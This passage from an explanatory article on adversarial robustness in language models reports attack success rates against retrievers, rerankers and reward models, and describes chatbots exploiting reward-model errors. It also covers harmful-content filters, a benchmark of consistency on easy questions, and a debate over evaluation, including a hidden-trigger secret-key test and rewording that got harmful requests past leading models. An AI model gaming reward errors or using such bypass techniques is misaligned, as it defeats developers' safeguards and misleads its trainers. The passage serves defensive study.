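Tamber and colleagues combined embedding attacks with three kinds of training on altered text. They trained reward models and two kinds of search model: *retrievers* (which find relevant passages) and *rerankers* (which put them in order). The table compares each model with and without adversarial training. Ordinary performance is the average score on standard tests, and the other columns show attack success rates.

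| Model | Ordinary performance | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 57.0 → 57.7 | 99.7% → 93.5% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 31.2% → 10.4% |
| Reranker | 61.5 → 62.4 | 94.2% → 80.8% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% |
| Reward model | 63.3 → 62.9 | 93.3% → 62.7% | 95.3% → 64.7% | 99.3% → 97.0% | 2.3% → 0.03% |

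Ordinary performance rose slightly for both search models and fell slightly for the reward model. Many attacks still succeeded, but they were usually harder to carry out. Attacking a reward model with character and word edits took 276 steps on average, up from 98. Training only against swaps or perturbed embeddings did not reliably protect against inserted sentences, so combining training methods mattered.

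Robust reward models can also help when there is no outside adversary. Training rewards a chatbot for any answer that its reward model overrates, which pushes the chatbot toward the reward model's errors. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with ordinary and with strongly adversarially trained reward models, then had a judge model compare their answers. In one setting, the judge preferred the chatbot trained with the robust reward model in 45.8% of comparisons and the other chatbot in 38.9%, with ties in the rest. The first chatbot did better even though its reward model had a higher loss on unmodified answers.

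Text also allows a defence that image classifiers lack, which is to have a separate classifier check requests and answers for harmful content. Schwinn and colleagues cite strong results for such filters. Filters also involve a trade-off, because lowering the threshold for blocking a request stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model can also give wrong answers to slightly changed questions when nobody is attacking it. The benchmark Humanity's First Exam tests whether models consistently give correct answers to easy, everyday questions and slight variations of them. It has 544 text and image prompts covering 20 basic abilities, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. In one prompt, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Google reports that the leading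 models improved significantly in the six months before the launch.

This test measures consistency, not adversarial robustness, because nobody searches for the variant most likely to make a particular model fail. Occasional random errors are enough to make a model inconsistent. A model with a 98% chance of being right on each independent try has only an 82% chance of being right ten times in a row. An adversary with thousands of tries could presumably make a model fail far more often, so a high score isn't evidence of adversarial robustness.

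### The objection that image research taught little about safety

Some AI safety researchers think that a decade of work on small image perturbations did little to make AI safe. They argue that adversarial training removes the errors developers can see and leaves the ones they can't, and that it rarely protects against other kinds of attack. It might even add new adversarial examples while removing old ones. The Qwen3-4B results fit this worry, since extra safety training made one attack less successful but made another more successful.

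Schwinn and colleagues put much of the blame on poor evaluation. Later attacks broke more than 50 published defences, often with methods that already existed when the defences came out. They fear that research on language models will repeat this pattern, with higher stakes and tests that are harder to reproduce. They propose separating the question of whether a model resists attacks from the question of what counts as harmful, and studying narrow problems with clear answers on openly available models.

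One proposal is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden phrase. The researchers know that a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one is too weak, and its failure can't count as evidence of robustness. Checking whether an attack succeeded doesn't require a judge model, because the key either appears in the output or doesn't.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that studying narrowly defined problems can miss real threats. Image networks that withstood small perturbations have failed against simple colour changes. People also got past most leading language models by merely rewording harmful requests, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

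One reply to the objection is that the statistical problem is the same for images and text. In both cases, a developer trains on a limited number of attacked examples and needs the model to withstand attacks on new ones. For any kind of input, robust test error is the sum of training error and the generalization gap. The lessons about evaluation also carry over, since weak attacks made image defences look better than they were, and a small search budget did the same for the search model of Tamber and colleagues.

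The reply is strongest when training and testing use the same attack. In the spam experiment, the gap on new examples was small, but moving the string to the start of the text still defeated the classifiers. An adversary facing a deployed chatbot can choose the kind of attack, so protection against known attacks on new examples covers only part of the risk. The more specific image findings, such as the effects of weight decay and of the size of a network's last stage, are less certain to carry over because none of these language-model studies tested them.
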